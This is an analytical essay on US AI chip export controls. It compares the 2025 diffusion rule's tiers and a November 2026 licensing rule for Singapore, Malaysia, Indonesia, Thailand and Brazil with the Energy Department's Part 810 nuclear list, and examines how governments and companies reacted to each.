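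A Brazilian company can avoid the new requirement by building in Portugal. This makes sense if BIS is worried about what happens to chips in Brazil, since BIS can infer little about that from the company's nationality.

There is a reasonable case for favoring American companies. Their executives and most of their assets are within reach of American courts, and the largest cloud companies would lose far more from a scandal than they would gain from secretly selling a few thousand chips. But an American headquarters does not guarantee honesty. Hao Global, which pleaded guilty to smuggling H100s and H200s, was a Texas company, and the largest smuggling prosecution is against people associated with a server maker in California.

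The test for Chinese companies has a different weakness, because a business can put its headquarters almost anywhere. Megaspeed's headquarters was in Singapore, so the test alone would not have required a license for its purchases, and BIS had to add the company to the Entity List to stop them. To address this, the November rule requires exporters and data centers to look for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in D:5 countries or Macau. It also covers computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, so it can apply to a Singaporean firm that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf. But a startup whose Chinese founders move it to Singapore and work for themselves may fall outside the test, and it is hard to say whether it should count as Chinese.

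### Approved for reactors, licensed for chips

Four of the five countries are generally authorized destinations under Part 810. The exception is Malaysia, which has no 123 agreement.

| Country | Part 810 list | NRC reactor component list | Chips under the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | No | License |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | License |
| Malaysia | No | No | License |
| Singapore | Yes, since September 2025 | No | License |
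| Thailand | Yes, since April 2026 | No | License |

Thailand's two changes of status came seven months apart. An American company can now send a reactor design to a Thai utility and report the transfer within 30 days, but the utility needs a license to buy a server with eight H100s for the design software.

The two lists assess different risks, so they don't contradict each other. The Secretary of Energy mainly has to judge whether Thailand might use reactor technology for weapons, or let someone else do so. BIS has to judge whether any trader, warehouse or data center in Thailand might pass chips to China. A government can be sincere about peaceful nuclear power and still know little about what is in the warehouses near its ports.

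The risk of diversion also depends on who is likely to buy the goods. China already has nuclear weapons and a large reactor industry, so it has little need to obtain ordinary American reactor manuals through Bangkok. It badly wants advanced chips, and its buyers pay well for them. Weak customs enforcement is therefore much more dangerous for chip exports than for exports of reactor manuals.

General authorization also excludes the most sensitive nuclear technology, whereas BIS's chip licensing covers the most sensitive product, and no inspectorate counts the chips afterwards.

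The explanation works well for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and reasonably well for Indonesia, which is near the same trade routes. It is weaker for Brazil. Without evidence that Brazilian traders or data centers have been passing on chips, it's hard to tell whether BIS found a risk there that the Energy Department has no reason to consider, or simply wanted a say in one large project.

### Is it still a tier system?

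Like the 2023 controls, the November rule is a tier system in the sense that it still sorts countries into groups with different access to the same chip. But it has dropped the features that made the diffusion rule unusual.

| | Diffusion rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Country on no list | Tier 2: license for large orders | No license |
| Companies with favored headquarters | United States and 18 partners | United States, in the five countries |
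| Limit on the total licensed for a country | 50,000 H100s, or up to 100,000 by agreement | None |
| Chips rented to companies based in D:5 or Macau | Limits on training the most advanced models | License above about 760 H100s |
| Weights of advanced closed models | License | No license |

The most important difference is how the two rules treat a country that BIS hasn't thought about. The diffusion rule put such a country in Tier 2, where large buyers had to apply. Under the new rule, its buyers can order any number of chips until the Secretary adds the country to the list. BIS has returned to listing restricted destinations, so it again risks noticing a new smuggling route only after the chips have gone.

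The data center control reduces that risk for rented chips because it applies in every country from the start, but it does not address buyers who lie. If smugglers move from Malaysia to a country outside all the restricted groups, they can again place large orders without telling BIS where the chips will go. The diffusion rule's worldwide requirement would have given BIS that information.

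## Diplomatic objections to being placed in a lower group

Governments that BIS put in Tier 2 made three complaints. Some feared that their companies would run short of chips. Others saw their placement as a sign that Washington trusted them less than it trusted their neighbors. Members of the European Union also objected that the rule divided a bloc meant to trade as one market. A government could make all three complaints together, but they called for different remedies.

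| Complaint | Who made it in 2025 | What would have answered it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of access | Polish digital ministry | A higher country cap, or approval for more data center operators |
| Loss of status | Polish president and technology associations | A place in Tier 1 |
| Unequal treatment within a bloc | European Commission, Baltic governments, members of the European Parliament | Tier 1 for all 27 EU members |

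### Poland and the supply of chips

Poland objected loudly in public, although it was unlikely to run short of chips soon. Polish government sources put the country's use at less than 10 percent of the new limit, according to Brussels Signal's *Not such close allies* (2025). That would be fewer than 5,000 H100s. Chips installed before 2025 didn't count against the cap, and neither did small orders, as Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025) pointed out. If the government's figure covered all the advanced chips in the country, Poland could have added ten times as many by the end of 2027 under ordinary licenses.

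Dariusz Standerski, the deputy minister for digital affairs, acknowledged the low figure but said the American policy would be a problem "in the longer term". His concern was reasonable, because the government wanted Poland to become a major center for AI development. In February 2025 the European Commission announced plans for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and one in Poland would have needed twice as many chips as the country's cap allowed. Its operator could have avoided the cap by becoming a validated end user, but the project would then have depended on a decision by BIS. A French operator building in France would only have had to sign a certification.

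### A second basket of allies

Polish politicians reacted more strongly to what Tier 2 seemed to imply about their country. President Andrzej Duda complained that Poland was "not among the closest allies" and had been put in a second group of less trusted countries, according to a translation in Small Wars Journal. In the Polish Information Technology Society's *Letter to the United States Embassy* (2025), three technology associations called the rule an unpleasant surprise and asked Washington to move Poland into the "First Category". An agreement to double Poland's cap would still have left the country in Tier 2.

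BIS had published no assessment of any country, so people drew their own conclusions about why 18 countries were in Tier 1. BIS had not described the group as a ranking of friendly countries, but *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, published by the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, described its members as close allies and partners of the United States. Standerski said the Biden administration had been unable to give Poland a specific reason for its placement, according to a report carried by Froggyweb.

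PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* reported that the Polish foreign ministry had expressed concern and obtained an American promise of consultations at the political and technical levels. Deputy Prime Minister Krzysztof Gawkowski raised the rule with Vice President JD Vance at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. By March, Standerski was calling the talks with the new administration very constructive and saw a "big chance" of promotion to Tier 1. He told a parliamentary committee that the administration would review objections from governments and companies until May 15, according to Polskie Radio. There is no sign that Poland threatened to retaliate or to buy Chinese chips instead.

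### A divided single market

The European Commission objected on the day BIS released the rule, in the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. The two officials said the EU should be able to buy American chips without limitations, because it was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They had already raised their concerns with the Biden administration and planned to raise them with the next one.

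The foreign ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and of damage to their national AI industries in the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*. Members of the European Parliament put a similar question to the Commission, and the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) announced a debate on it that February. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) said the rule also treated NATO allies unequally.

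The complaint that the rule would divide the EU's single market was the hardest for BIS to answer. The EU created that market to make a company's home country irrelevant. Even with a higher cap for Poland, Polish companies would have been worse off than French ones, and because of the headquarters test, a Polish company couldn't have avoided the cap by building its data center in Germany.

Comparable public protests from Switzerland, Israel, India and the governments of Southeast Asia are hard to find. The leaders of India and the United States addressed the subject in a joint statement on February 13, 2025, promising a plan to build large AI data centers in India with American technology and to identify the obstacles. Governments outside the EU had no equivalent of the Commission to speak for them, and they may have expected to get more from talking privately with a new president than from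 complaining publicly, so the apparent lack of public protest doesn't show that they were content with Tier 2.

### Companies, senators and the rule's defenders

Nvidia called the rule a "sweeping overreach" and complained that the Biden administration had drafted it in secret. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip makers, also protested, according to eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden’s AI chip sales restrictions*. Microsoft, whose objection was narrower, urged President Trump's team to stop applying the Tier 2 limits to a group of American allies and warned that buyers would otherwise turn to China.

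These companies had more at stake than most of the governments did. Nvidia would have needed permission for large sales to most of the world. As a universal validated end user, Microsoft could have put no more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country. It was also committing money to those countries, including a $700 million investment in Poland announced in February 2025.

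In April 2025 seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule, also warning that it would drive customers toward Chinese suppliers. This argument is plausible for the long run, but Chinese companies were short of advanced chips in 2025, so a Polish or Indian buyer could not easily have replaced 50,000 H100s with Chinese products that year.

The Biden White House responded to the complaint about access by saying that the license-free allowance would cover the overwhelming majority of chip orders and that governments could raise their caps by agreement. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also expected the next administration to make changes after the comment period, in effect inviting governments like Poland's to argue for a better tier. These responses did not explain why Poland was in Tier 2 and Ireland in Tier 1.

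Anthropic, the American AI developer, supported the tiers but asked the Commerce Department to lower the limit on small license-free orders, which it described as a route for smugglers. It also wanted countries with secure data centers to be able to get more chips through agreements with Washington. Nvidia dismissed Anthropic's descriptions of smuggling methods as "tall tales". Both companies had a commercial interest in the rule, since Nvidia sells chips abroad and Anthropic competes with foreign developers who would like to buy them.

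### Did diplomacy end the tiers?

When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, it cited the burden on American companies and the harm to innovation. It also said the rule would have damaged relations with "dozens of countries" by downgrading them to "second-tier status". Agencies tend to give every respectable reason they have for reversing a policy, so this list doesn't show which reason mattered most.

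The way BIS withdrew the rule suggests that it was not mainly trying to satisfy Poland and the European Commission. It could have done that with a short amendment adding the 17 EU members outside Tier 1 to the list and leaving the rest of the rule in place. This would have fully resolved the complaints about status and unequal treatment, which raising the caps could not have done. BIS instead abandoned the tiers for every country, including those whose governments had said little in public.

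Industry pressure fits that outcome better than diplomatic objections do. Nvidia objected to the whole system, and the announcement freed most of Nvidia's customers from it. Microsoft had asked for a smaller change than the one announced.

A wish to negotiate each country's access separately explains the rescission at least as well as the diplomatic objections do. BIS announced it on the day President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia, and within days he had agreed AI partnerships with the Saudis and the UAE. A published cap of 50,000 H100s would have limited what he could offer, and a promise to waive it for one Gulf state would have given every other Tier 2 government a precedent to cite.

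The change of administration made the rule's withdrawal possible but doesn't fully explain it. President Trump had little reason to protect a rule that his predecessor issued a week before leaving office, but his administration kept the Biden-era license requirements for chips going to China and waited almost four months before rejecting the tiers.

BIS's later conduct is also evidence that diplomatic objections were not the main cause of the withdrawal. In November 2026 the same administration put five countries on a new list and warned of import restrictions, so it was willing to offend friendly governments when it had another purpose. The allied protests of 2025 probably made the withdrawal easier to justify, but industry pressure and the president's preference for individual deals seem to have contributed more to it. Only records of the administration's internal discussions could separate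 the effects of those two causes.

### Five governments in November 2026

The five countries on the November list (Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil) complained less about their status than Poland had, even though BIS had called them diversion risks, a more serious charge than any it made against Poland.

Two Singaporean ministries responded the next morning that they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and exploring with US officials how to give Singaporean companies "trusted access", according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). They defended Singapore's reputation as a business hub under the rule of law and said they did not condone companies that used a connection with the country to break other countries' export rules. The ministries did not dispute BIS's judgment about diversion in their statement.

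Thailand came close to accepting that judgment. Kirida Bhaopichitr, its vice minister for commerce, said the country was "prepared" for the rule, did not want to be a transshipment hub and would examine data centers more closely (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

Before it was listed, Indonesia had helped American investigators by raiding the local subsidiary of Megaspeed at the FBI's request. Ang cites a newspaper report that Indonesian officials found unused server racks with no chips in them. That finding gives BIS at least some basis for including Indonesia, although it doesn't show where the chips went.

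The Indonesian government then announced three measures, described in Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). It would agree on a single national position, tighten its supervision of data centers and ask Washington how licensing would work. Communication minister Meutya Hafid told data center operators to find out who their customers were and what those customers used the computers for. She also played down the damage, noting that exports were still possible with a license and that the rule did not cover most AI services Indonesians used.

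Malaysia had the most to lose. It had attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators to comply. He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the limits on serving outside customers, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Two weeks later he was less patient, asking parliament how the Americans expected Malaysia to enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

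On December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said he would accept a condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States, but would not let Washington stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He had told President Trump this in person at a summit in Manila, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The November rule restricts what enters Malaysia and contains no such condition on what leaves its factories, so Anwar seems to have been describing wider trade negotiations. His concern, Malaysia's freedom to do business with China, differed from the three complaints European governments made.

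Brazil's response was the least specific. *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) reports that the government was assessing the impact. The listing came during a wider quarrel. *Batalha dos chips e guerra comercial reacendem briga Lula-Trump* (Galão, 2026) reports that in the same week Brazil asked the World Trade Organization to investigate American tariffs, and President Trump said he had told the Philippines to stop buying Brazilian food. The WTO request did not concern the chips. Washington blocked it on November 24, though Brazil could force an investigation by asking again in December.

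In late November Nvidia stopped shipping AI servers to four of the five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand), according to Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026). The rule's license requirement did not call for a halt, and it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg told reporters on December 1 that only trusted partners would keep their access to American technology, and that he looked forward to working with Singapore and Indonesia on secure exports.

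The protests were louder in 2025, when Poland had lost no chips, than in 2026, when deliveries stopped. Megaspeed must be part of the reason, because a government that denounces the rule while its own police are looking for missing chips risks seeming to defend the smugglers. The threat of import restrictions gave the five governments another reason for caution. They could also hope for approval, because BIS had promised case-by-case review and set no cap on what it could license. But BIS again left governments to guess at its reasons. The rule gives no country-by-country account of the evidence, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) observed.

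The November list also divided the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Four of the five listed countries are members, but Vietnam and the Philippines, also members, were not subject to the new requirement. None of the four governments made an argument like the European Commission's. ASEAN has no common trade authority, and its internal market is much less integrated than the EU's, so unequal treatment of its members causes less disruption.

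### Objections to the 2015 nuclear list

No foreign government appears to have protested publicly when the Energy Department adopted its list of permitted destinations in 2015, whereas Warsaw and Brussels both objected publicly to the 2025 AI diffusion rule. Some governments may have complained privately to a US embassy in 2015, which would leave no public record.

The objections came from companies, mostly utilities, reactor suppliers and their trade association, rather than from governments. Some exporters warned that the new list would offend friendly governments, but no diplomatic problem became visible.

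Comments during the rulemaking also raised the status of particular countries. The department's final decisions mostly followed the state of each country's agreements:

| Country | Decision in 2015 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Listed in part | Arrangements with the IAEA covered only some reactors |
| Ukraine | Listed, with advance notice | Dependence on Russia, but also loss of control over territory |
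| Croatia | Listed | Joined Euratom in 2013 |
| Vietnam | Listed | New 123 agreement in 2014 |
| Norway | Kept | Agreement had expired, but talks on a new one were under way |
| Thailand | Dropped | Agreement had expired |
| India | Still needed specific authorization | Had an agreement, but remained outside the nonproliferation treaty |

India pressed Washington for years over American restrictions on its nuclear organizations, but mainly over the Entity List, from which BIS removed three of them in January 2025. Under Part 810, India worked within the existing authorization process, although its agreement with the United States and large nuclear program might have made it seem the most likely country to object. In March 2025 the Energy Department authorized the American company Holtec to share small reactor technology with three named companies in India.

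### Why the nuclear list caused less trouble

The small amount of trade at stake explains most of the difference. According to the department, the countries that lost general authorization in 2015 had no civil nuclear programs. Their governments had nothing to gain from a public dispute over reactor technology that nobody there planned to buy. Egypt was building a nuclear power plant when it lost general authorization in 2022. It seems not to have protested publicly either, but Russia was supplying the reactors.

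Older nuclear disputes support the same explanation, that controls can cause serious diplomatic trouble when they threaten trade a country already relies on. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required stricter terms for American nuclear exports, including fuel on which foreign power plants depended. The European Community resisted reopening its agreement, and for a time the United States stopped sending it enriched uranium. Presidents had to renew a waiver for Euratom every year until the mid-1990s. India accused the United States of breaking its promise to supply the Tarapur power station, and in 1980 President Carter overruled the NRC to send the fuel.

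Those disputes also show that a treaty basis does not always prevent objections. Euratom and India both had agreements with the United States in 1978, and the disputes were about those agreements. Since then, though, the Euratom agreement has prevented the complaint that BIS provoked in Europe, because the Energy Department lists all 27 EU members and so does not place Poland below France.

A known route to promotion probably also makes countries less likely to object. Thai officials knew that they needed a new 123 agreement, negotiated one and returned to the list. Standerski's complaint that nobody could tell Poland why it was in Tier 2 shows how frustrating it is to have no such route. But the route can't explain the lack of objections in 2015, since most of the countries that lost their status had no interest in negotiating an agreement.

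The evidence that quantity caps caused resentment is weaker. Part 810 has no caps, so one Indian company's approval never uses up another's allowance. This removes a source of resentment, but Poland was using less than a tenth of its cap when it protested. Its leaders talked mostly about trust, and raising the cap to 500,000 chips would still have left Poland outside the first group.

The pace of change also had some effect on how governments responded. The Energy Department proposed its list in 2011, revised it in 2013 and adopted it in 2015, so governments had more than three years to ask for changes in private. The diffusion rule took effect on the day BIS released it. Surprise alone isn't enough to produce an angry response, however. The November 2026 rule took effect three days after its release, and Singapore first responded that it was studying the details.
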